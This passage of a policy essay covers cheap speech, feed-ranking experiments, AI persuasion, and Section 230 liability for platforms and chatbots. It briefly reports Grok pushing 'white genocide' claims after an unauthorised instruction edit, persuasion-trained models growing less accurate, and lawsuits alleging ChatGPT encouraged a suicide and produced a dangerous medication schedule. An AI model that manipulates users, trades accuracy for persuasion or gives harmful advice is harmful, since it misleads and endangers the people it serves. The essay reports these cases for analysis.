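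Other cases fit Benkler better. Eliot Higgins, a British office worker with no training in journalism, started a blog in 2012 that identified weapons in videos of the Syrian war. Bellingcat, the group he founded, later traced the missile launcher that shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine to a Russian brigade. In May 2020 Darnella Frazier, aged 17, filmed a Minneapolis policeman kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police had first described Floyd's death as a medical incident, and before cheap speech that account might well have stood.

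The activist Tarana Burke began using the phrase "me too" in 2006 to support survivors of sexual violence, but relatively few people noticed. In October 2017, days after newspapers exposed the film producer Harvey Weinstein, the actress Alyssa Milano asked her followers to post the same words, and millions of people did. Burke had been free to speak to the world for eleven years, but the #MeToo movement reached a mass audience only after someone famous used the phrase. That attention then allowed a very large number of ordinary people to be heard.

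### Is a concentrated audience bad for democracy?

Concentration is not harmful in itself. In the 1960s most Americans who watched the news watched one of three networks, and people now often remember that period fondly. Wider choice can also do harm. Volokh feared that readers would shut out opinions they disliked and no longer share a common set of facts. Markus Prior, in another chapter of *The Hyperlinked Society*, argued that choice polarises elections without changing anyone's mind. People who prefer entertainment stop seeing the news and vote less, and because they tend to be moderates, the remaining voters are more partisan.

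*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of the evidence. It draws on 496 articles and classifies 354 reported associations between digital media use and ten political outcomes as good or bad for democracy. Digital media use was mostly associated with more political participation and, less consistently, more knowledge. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions and more polarisation, populism and hatred. The benefits appeared mainly in emerging democracies and the harms in established ones. Only 24 articles could support claims about cause and effect, and their findings were broadly similar.

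The review counts the direction of each effect but not its size, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Few of its studies found no effect, which may mean that researchers did not publish such results. Only 13 of the 354 measurements came from studies with plans registered in advance. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* (2025), another team repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and got the same results. But the second review used the same method, so it has the same weaknesses, and the original reviewers still ask what causes what.

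Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found much less. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, and published the first results in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and polarisation stayed the same. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, which had almost no effect on polarisation. However, a smaller study that Allcott helped run in 2018 had found that leaving Facebook reduced it.

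An experiment on X gave a different result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran it without the company's help, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Those who moved the other way hardly changed.

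Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted traditional news outlets, and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off. This may explain part of the conflict with the Meta experiments, which only switched an algorithm off. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that years of exposure might already have shaped people's views by then. However, the X experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

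A third experiment changed only one feature of the feed. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. By contrast, a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In the Meta experiment, for example, Facebook users saw more untrustworthy content but less incivility.

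These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different algorithms. Meta had also adopted emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so its algorithm was probably spreading less of it than usual, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024. X's algorithm leaned right in 2023, and another owner could make it lean left. None of these experiments can measure what happens when politicians and editors start writing for the feed, because that affects everyone, including the control group. On this evidence, ranking can shift opinions by a few points in a few weeks. That effect is too small to explain the state of American politics, but it could matter in a close election.

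### Cheap AI and scarce listeners

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". If so, anyone could get expert advice and write or compose like a professional. The claim about advice is the stronger of the two. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the less skilled. Getting advice from AI also doesn't depend on winning an audience. A tenant who uses a chatbot to understand a lease benefits even if everyone else does the same.

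Some uses of AI, such as writing job application letters, help a person only if the result stands out. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied what happened on a freelancing website once AI could write a tailored letter for anybody. Employers had valued these letters because they took effort to write. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if letters lose this value entirely, employers will hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This shift comes from employers losing information, though some people will call it democratisation.

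Music is now a direct test of Volokh's first example. The streaming service Deezer reported in October that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). These tracks draw only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically from software that plays a track to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, people listening to AI-generated tracks could account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

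The comparison is a little unfair, since new uploads compete with decades of older music. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the low figure partly reflects its own decision. But that decision supports the general point, because a service that controls recommendations can strongly influence whether half of its new music finds listeners.

AI may differ from earlier cheap speech because it can argue with each listener individually. In British experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the person added little. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With this training, a small open-weight model could match a much larger commercial one, so the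 ability to persuade may spread widely.

However, participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation, whereas a campaign must first get a voter to talk to its chatbot. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) took this into account and estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. They also judged that conventional methods were still easier to use on a large scale. Persuasion by AI will be most powerful for those who already have people's attention, such as the companies that run popular assistants.

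### Who controls the answers?

A search engine gives its user a page of links, while an assistant usually gives one answer. Pew found that in March 2025, Americans clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of the visits that had one. Small publishers could once hope to reach readers through the first page of results, but an assistant may use their work without sending them any.

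In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) argues that whoever controls AI controls how it frames questions, which answers it gives and which values are in its default settings. This control can be direct. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users on X about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. A newspaper owner who wants a new editorial line has to get it past journalists, some of whom will object or leak, but at xAI one edit was enough. People noticed the edit because it was so clumsy. Advertising gives companies another reason to influence answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said they would not affect the chatbot's answers.

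Komaitis puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero", because its architecture is centralised. This is far too confident. It repeats the old mistake of predicting a technology's political effects from its design. The internet's design was open, yet audiences still became concentrated. There is also evidence that AI could help. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An assistant can also mislead its users, though, and the company that runs it decides which it is set up to do.

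Users can switch assistants, or run an open-weight model with their own instructions, but most will probably keep whatever their phone or browser offers. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on other companies' products, far more than it would pay if people readily changed the setting. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine or its Gemini assistant, but let it keep paying for placement. Four months later Apple announced that a new version of Siri, the assistant on every iPhone, would be based on Google's models. Google already supplies the assistant on most Android phones, so its models may soon underlie the default assistants on most of the world's smartphones.

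## The liability shield for websites and the question of liability for AI

Section 230, an American law passed in 1996, usually protects platforms from liability for what their users post, even when a post ruins someone's reputation or puts people in danger. The author of the post is still responsible. The law is Goldman's example of the favourable treatment the internet got in its early years. Lawyers and legislators now disagree about whether it protects the companies that make chatbots, and whether it should.

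### The problem Congress wanted to solve

Libel law had long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter is liable as if it had written the letter, because its editors chose to print it. A bookshop is liable for a libellous book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book said, since no bookseller can read everything on the shelves.

CompuServe, an online service, carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about journalism that an outside company wrote and uploaded. A competitor of *Rumorville* called Cubby sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter. In 1991 a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a library and ruled in its favour, because it had no chance to review the newsletter before subscribers could read it.

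Prodigy, another online service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It screened posts for offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud over a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million, and in May 1995 a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared. Prodigy was receiving about 60,000 messages a day and could not have checked them all. (The firm's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

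After these two cases, a service that deleted some bad posts risked liability for every one it missed, while a service that deleted nothing was fairly safe. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) repeats an earlier description of this as a "perverse incentive" not to moderate. Doctorow (2026) writes in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* that most platforms responded by removing nothing. This is probably an overstatement, because the Prodigy ruling came from a single trial judge and the House of Representatives voted to override it less than three months later.

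Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 so that websites would not risk liability by moderating content. Clause (c)(1) forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", meaning someone else. Clause (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Neither clause affects federal criminal law or copyright, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

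### How a hoax widened the shield

In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisement told buyers to phone Ken Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. He sued AOL for acting too slowly and failing to block the repeats.

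In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230(c)(1) protected AOL even after it had received a complaint. Zeran had a good argument that the section didn't cover distributors, since it mentions only publishers, and that a distributor such as a bookshop is liable once it knows about a libel. The court rejected this argument because it considered distributors a kind of publisher. It also worried that if complaints created liability, anyone who disliked a post could complain, and a service would find it cheaper to delete the post than to investigate.

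Other courts followed. A service could now leave up a post it knew was libellous without being liable, which went well beyond reversing the Prodigy decision. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this broad reading in 2020, but the Supreme Court avoided the issue in a 2023 case on Section 230.

### What the shield changed

Section 230 lets online services get many lawsuits dismissed at the start, before either side has to hand over documents or question witnesses. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would allow the claim. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, has estimated that such a motion costs $15,000 to $80,000 and that continuing through the exchange of evidence can cost $500,000 or more. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), Mike Masnick calls this early, cheap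 dismissal the law's real benefit.

The benefit is largest for services that consist mostly of users' posts. A review site publishes complaints about businesses that can afford lawyers, and losing a few motions could close it. But the growth of such sites doesn't prove that they needed so broad a shield. YouTube became enormous under a separate 1998 copyright law that requires hosts to remove infringing material promptly after the owner complains. That law has also led to the wrongful removals that the *Zeran* court feared. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues reported that nearly 30% of the takedown requests in a large sample were of questionable validity.

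The shield also left companies with little legal reason to prevent harm they could foresee. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send strangers to Herrick's home and workplace for sex. According to Herrick's suit, more than a thousand men came, and Grindr did nothing useful about some 100 complaints. After dozens of complaints, Grindr could easily have predicted more visits. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no way to keep out an abusive user. A federal court ruled that Section 230 barred most of his claims, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019.

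Congress narrowed the shield in 2018. Within days of the Senate's vote, Craigslist closed its entire personals section because it did not want to risk its other services over a few illegal advertisements. Most of the people who lost their advertisements had done nothing illegal.

### What the First Amendment would protect anyway

People often blame Section 230 for speech that would be legal without it. Most hateful or misleading posts break no law, so nobody could successfully sue the author over them, let alone the platform. Distributors also had some constitutional protection long before the internet. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. In 2024 the Court described platforms' choices about which posts to carry as their own expression, so Section 230(c)(2)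 partly duplicates a constitutional right.

Ordinary law might also have corrected the Prodigy decision. In 1999 New York's highest court held, without relying on Section 230, that Prodigy was not the publisher of messages an impostor had sent in a teenager's name. In 2023 the US Supreme Court likewise applied ordinary principles of liability, rather than Section 230, when it held that Twitter had not aided terrorism by hosting and recommending Islamic State's posts.

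Section 230 therefore adds less protection than its critics and defenders often suggest. It lets platforms end weak suits quickly and cheaply. It also protects a service that knowingly leaves up a libel against a private person, where the First Amendment would probably allow liability. Repeal would change who wins cases like Zeran's, but in many others the platform would still win, only more slowly and at greater expense.

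### Original sin or protection for small sites?

Jovan Kurbalija directs DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy. In CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*, he argues that two events on 8 February 1996, Barlow's Declaration and the signing of Section 230, are the original sin of digital governance and, increasingly, of AI governance. In his view, the myth of a separate cyberspace helped justify exempting one industry from responsibilities that bind newspapers, carmakers and drug companies. He agrees with Judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in 1996 that the internet no more needed its own branch of law than horses did. Kurbalija thinks that anyone who creates, runs and profits from a technology should answer for its foreseeable effects. He objects that a law meant for a young industry still protects companies worth trillions of dollars.

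His account of the history is shaky. Barlow wrote the Declaration in response to the Act, and the House had passed the first version of Section 230 six months earlier, so the Declaration can't have influenced the text. The shield also had some precedent, since telephone companies were not liable for what callers said. But his point about size does not depend on the history, and it is harder to answer.

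Doctorow replies that the largest companies need the shield least. A volunteer who runs a message board cannot tell whether one member has libelled another, because that depends on whether the accusation is true, which may take a trial to establish. Meta can pay for moderators and lawyers, and Doctorow thinks it would happily accept repeal if its small rivals went out of business. He writes that liability for members' posts nearly destroyed an e-mail list he helped start for a small arts organisation in the early 1990s.

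Some evidence supports this suspicion about Meta. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2021 that large platforms should keep their immunity only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content, and Meta had already built such systems. Doctorow exaggerates when he calls this support for deleting Section 230, but a condition that an established company already meets could still make it harder for a rival to grow.

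The podcaster Brian Reed supports repealing Section 230. He points out that families of people murdered at Sandy Hook school won more than a billion dollars from the broadcaster Alex Jones, who had called the massacre a hoax, but could not sue YouTube, which had made money from the videos in which he said so. Masnick responds in Techdirt's *Before Advocating To Repeal Section 230, It Helps To First Understand* (2025) that much of the verdict resulted from Jones's default for ignoring court orders, so the size of the award is a poor guide to what YouTube would have owed. But this does not answer Reed's complaint that YouTube had no legal reason to stop profiting from a libel after learning of it.

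Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different defendants in mind. One compromise would make a service liable only if it ignores a court's finding that a post is unlawful. This would protect Doctorow's volunteer, who would no longer have to judge whether a post is true, and it would have let the Sandy Hook families enforce a court's finding against YouTube. It would have done little for Zeran, who did not know whom to sue and needed help within hours.

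### From users' posts to product design

Plaintiffs got around the shield by suing over what a company had built. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop this potentially discriminatory content and could not claim the shield for it. The site kept its protection for an open comment box where users wrote whatever they liked.

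In 2021 the same court went further in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Many users believed that the app rewarded them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. Three young men died when their car crashed soon after one of them used the filter. Their parents' claim did not depend on any message, because the filter would have been just as dangerous if nobody had posted the result. The court let the suit go ahead.

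On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a case built on the same idea. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had damaged her mental health. Chauhan and Singh explain in *AI Regulation* that her lawyers blamed endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications, and recommendations designed to keep her watching. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled in November 2025 that Section 230 might cover features tied to displaying other people's posts, but did not automatically bar claims about features such as endless scrolling. She let the case go to trial, where jurors were instructed to ignore the content Kaley had seen.

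The jury found both companies negligent and decided that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It also found that Meta had failed to warn of a danger to minors that the company knew or should have known about. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, YouTube's owner. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, and both companies appealed in July.

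Content and design are harder to separate than the jury instructions suggest. Endless scrolling would not keep people on an app that had nothing worth watching, so some of the harm must come through the posts. Ranking is especially hard to classify because it is both a design feature and a decision about what to show. In 2024 one federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a deadly challenge to a ten-year-old girl was TikTok's own speech and fell outside the shield. The next year another held that the shield covered Facebook's ranking of racist posts. Masnick argues that a recommendation is an opinion, which the First Amendment protects even when software produces it. Claims about notifications at night are easier to defend, since Meta could stop sending them without knowing what any post contained.

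### A defence, not a right to avoid trial

Kaley's case was in a state court. Thousands of similar suits are before a federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who ruled that Section 230 blocked some of the claims and let others continue. Meta appealed at once. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal as premature.

A party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The privacy group EPIC explains that a party could otherwise prolong a case and raise its cost by appealing one ruling after another. Courts make an exception for the few rights that would be lost by going to trial. For example, a government official with immunity from suit has a right not to go through a trial. A defence to liability is an argument that the defendant did nothing unlawful, which an appeals court can still accept after the trial. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides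 only a defence to liability.

Meta relied on a sentence in the statute saying that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read this as a rule about which law prevails. She noted that Congress has written "immune from suit" into other statutes when it meant to grant that immunity. The sentence was also one of several "minor modifications" to the House's text, and she thought it would be surprising for one of them to create such a rare immunity. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the law, for the opposite view, that the negotiators added the sentence to prevent litigation.

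Masnick recalls the Ninth Circuit's own warning in the Roommates.com case that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if they had to fight every claim. Cope (2026) makes a similar argument for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* and expects services to delete lawful posts to avoid lawsuits.

The ruling is narrower than these criticisms make it sound. Trial judges can still dismiss a suit at the start under Section 230, as Gonzalez Rogers did with some of these claims. A service that loses a motion to dismiss now has to wait until after judgment to appeal, unless the courts permit an earlier appeal. This still matters to a small site, which may have to settle before an appeals court can correct the judge's mistake. The federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states has followed the same rule since 2016, but far fewer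 technology companies face suits there than in California.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Section 230 covers product design. A trial of state governments' claims against Meta opened in Oakland the following week. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed on 26 August to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. That is about a month of its 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and limit displays of "like" counts. These are changes to design, but Meta also promised controls on content about eating disorders and self-harm, which require it to assess posts. Because the case settled, it set no precedent on where design ends and publishing begins.

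### Is a chatbot's answer someone else's content?

The shield covers only information from "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. A post can therefore have more than one provider, and a service loses protection for whatever it helped to create. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling against LiveRamp, which sold files on individuals. The court held that LiveRamp was responsible for creating the files, although its marketplace also contained material from others.

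Under this wording, a chatbot's developer has a weak claim to the shield. Other people wrote the text that the model learned from, but the model composes the answer, using weights that the developer trained. Developers may argue that the model only remixes existing text, but Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before and are still liable for libel. If a false accusation did not exist until a chatbot made it, there is no other author to hold responsible. Cox and Wyden have said that they did not intend their law to cover answers that a chatbot composes.

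Crowell & Moring's *The pipe not the posts* argues that Section 230 extends to generative AI. It relies on decisions that protected neutral tools and on the Supreme Court's description of Twitter's algorithm as "agnostic" about content. But that algorithm delivered finished posts written by other people. The comparison works better when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word or corrects the spelling in a user's letter.

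Some early court rulings on the question involve advertising. In *Bouck*, investors sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements on its platforms, and a federal judge in California let claims continue on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a creator of the advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the judge assumed the investors' account was true and that the ruling does not bind other courts. Another California judge dismissed a similar suit in March 2026 because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the advertisements (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*).

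Kurbalija assumes that Section 230 already shields AI companies, but he cites no ruling to support this. The best-known injury case did not produce such a ruling. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. The company relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that she also found it plausible that the company owed a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

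OpenAI faces a growing number of suits. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and their case was still open in early 2026. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling concerned overlap with cases in state court, so it gives little sign of who will win. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits on 16 October.

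OpenAI has defences even without a shield. One suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also won a case under ordinary libel law, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because it warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

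### The same bad advice from three sources

In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Suppose a patient follows an equally dangerous schedule and has a severe seizure.

If she found it in a stranger's post on a health forum, Section 230 protects the forum, even if other members had complained about the post. She can sue the post's author if she can find them. Even without Section 230, she would have a hard case against the forum. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, because publishers have no general duty to check their authors' facts.

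If a search engine led her to the post, Section 230 protects the search company too. The protection covers the extract under the link, since an appeals court held in 2016 that Google was not responsible for how its software had trimmed a page. But Google now often puts an AI summary above the links. If the summary quotes the post, Google can argue that the words are still the stranger's. That argument is much weaker if Google's model combines several pages into a schedule that appears on none of them.

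If a chatbot wrote the schedule after she told it her dose, she has no stranger to sue. Section 230 probably does not apply, so ordinary law would govern the case. OpenAI could compare the chatbot's answer to the mushroom book. She could reply that the same 1991 decision distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A personal medication schedule seems closer to a chart than to the mushroom book. She would still have to prove that the schedule caused her seizure, and OpenAI would point to its warnings and ask why she had not called her doctor.

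She receives the same words each time, but only the chatbot's developer directly influenced how they were written. The forum could delete the post only after somebody noticed it. The developer could have tested in advance how its model responds to questions about stopping medicine, and one change to the model could alter the answer for every later user.

### Should AI developers have a shield?

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill stating that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin would let people sue the makers of AI systems under product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a limited shield in a 2025 bill, which would protect developers from many suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish details of how their models work. Since January 2026, California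 has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Whether Congress should override state rules like this is part of the dispute over when to legislate.

Developers can make one good argument from the history of Section 230, which is that they cannot read every answer before a user does, just as Prodigy could not read 60,000 messages a day. If they were liable for every mistake, they might make their models refuse all medical questions, including those from people who have no doctor. Small developers and those who publish open-weight models would suffer most, because they can't afford long cases and don't control what others do with their models.

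This is a good reason not to make developers pay for every error, but negligence law makes them pay only when they failed to take reasonable care. A full shield would also have a worse effect for chatbots than for forums. Under Section 230, the victim of a forum post can still sue its author, but if chatbot answers were shielded, the victim of one would often have nobody to sue.

Lummis's bill partly avoids this problem, because a patient could still sue the doctor. That makes sense if the doctor can check the model's answer, but less sense as models become better than the doctors who are supposed to check them. A doctor may then be liable for an error they couldn't realistically have caught.

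The Prodigy case has a closer equivalent in AI. If a developer tests its model for dangerous medical advice and finds some, a plaintiff can use the results to show that the developer knew of the problem. Not testing avoids creating that evidence, although a court may find the lack of testing careless in itself. American rules of evidence already stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but they do not generally protect the tests that revealed the fault. Congress could extend similar protection to safety tests. The protection would have to be narrow, because a broad rule could keep out evidence like the internal documents Kaley's lawyers relied on, in which Meta's executives discussed attracting children as young as eleven. One workable rule would protect a developer only if it promptly fixed the dangers it found.

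## Who made the rules when governments held back

Section 230 let American websites remove posts or leave them up, so someone other than a court had to decide which to remove. Johnson and Post had expected the users of each part of the network to make their own rules. Anyone who disliked one community's rules could leave for another, so those who stayed had in effect consented.

LambdaMOO, a text-based world hosted at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried to run itself this way. Players typed commands to move their characters and speak. In December 1992 the programmers in charge, known as wizards, announced that they would stick to technical work and leave social disputes to the players. Three months later a player used a program to make other people's characters appear to perform degrading sexual acts. Many players wanted him removed but had no procedure for deciding it, and in the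 end one wizard deleted his account. The founder, Pavel Curtis, then introduced petitions and binding votes. In May 1996, three months after Barlow's Declaration, the wizards took back the power to settle social disputes because they had found they could not avoid settling them.

### The right to leave

In *Cyberspace Self-Governance* (2000), the law professor Neil Netanel examined the claim that online communities were more democratic than elected governments. He set aside the claims that they were more efficient and that states could not control them, because he thought other critics had already refuted both.

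Some supporters of self-government imagined users voting directly on common questions, and others expected each discussion group to develop its own norms by talking. Netanel thought that easy movement undermined both hopes, because a group whose members come and go can't develop stable norms. Other supporters relied only on the freedom to leave, and would accept even a dictatorship as long as its members could find another community. Netanel replied that leaving might be much harder than they assumed, so dissenters would stay and put up with the rules. Competition between communities' rules could also allow discrimination and the silencing of minorities. If users created a body to prevent this, they would have reinvented the state, with the same distance between rulers and ruled that they complained about. He wanted democratic governments to step in selectively, for example to protect privacy,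 and to weigh each intervention against the harm to free speech and association.

He was right that people lose something by leaving a social network. A network is useful because other people are on it, which economists call a network effect. If a woman with 200 friends on one network moves to a better one that only ten of them use, she loses that connection to the other 190, and each of them would face much the same loss by following her. They might all be better off if they moved together, but nobody can organise it.

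Companies also made it hard for people to move their contacts and data to other services. In 2008 a start-up called Power Ventures let people manage their accounts on several social networks from one site. Facebook told it to stop, tried to block it and sued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken a federal anti-hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after the warning, although Facebook's users had given it permission.

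After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the rival network Mastodon grew to about 2.5 million monthly users, but fell to about 1.8 million by early January. Meta's Threads signed up 100 million people in five days in July 2023. Threads let Instagram users keep their names and follow the same people instead of starting again, so the easiest way to leave Twitter was to join a network run by another large company.

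Exit works better when people can take their work with them. In 2002 many of the volunteers who wrote the Spanish Wikipedia feared that the site would carry advertising. Its licence let anyone copy the articles, so the volunteers copied them to a server at the University of Seville and continued there. Wikipedia dropped the idea of advertising. Reddit's volunteer moderators had less power. In June 2023 they closed more than 8,000 forums in protest at new charges for outside apps, but Reddit owned the site and warned that it could replace moderators who kept their forums shut. Most forums reopened, and the charges stayed.

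Julie Cohen's *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law* (2019) argued that freedom from law had strengthened private power. Barlow had predicted that governments' laws would mean little online. Cohen thinks this came true in a way he did not intend, because the legal protections that failed included those for users' rights. Campaigners for an open internet had treated strict privacy rules as a threat to openness and trusted users to look after themselves. Companies such as Google and Facebook then invited everyone to publish freely, collected data on what people did, and used it to decide what each person saw.

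Cohen rightly does not blame Barlow's followers for all of this. The European Union has had a data protection law since 1995, and the same companies came to dominate there. But she has a good reply to people who say Facebook only reflects divisions its users already had. If so, she argues, there was never much reason to expect those users to govern themselves well without institutions.

### What happened to one photograph

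The law professor Kate Klonick interviewed former employees of the large platforms. *The New Governors* (2018), her paper, describes how the platforms make and apply rules. It opens with a photograph from the Vietnam War of a naked nine-year-old girl, Kim Phúc, running from a napalm attack. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted the photograph on Facebook with other pictures that had changed the history of war.

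The photograph broke a written rule against images of naked children. In Facebook's early years, about a dozen people had moderated the site with a short list of banned content and an instruction to take down whatever made them feel bad. That worked while they sat in one office and had similar instincts. As the company hired moderators around the world, it wrote much more detailed rules so that they would all reach the same answer. Detailed rules are easier to apply consistently but handle unusual cases badly.

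Facebook could find a forbidden image in two ways. Software compared new uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and blocked any match before anyone saw it. For most other material, the company waited for users to complain, which they did more than a million times a day. (It later relied much more on automatic detection, but in January 2025 it said it would go back to waiting for complaints about less serious violations.)

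Reported posts went to a large group of moderators, many of them contractors, who had little time for each one. Supervisors took the harder cases and passed a few to lawyers and policy staff at headquarters. Former employees told Reuters that Facebook had used the photograph in Egeland's post during training as an example of what to remove, so moderators might still have removed it if they had given it more thought.

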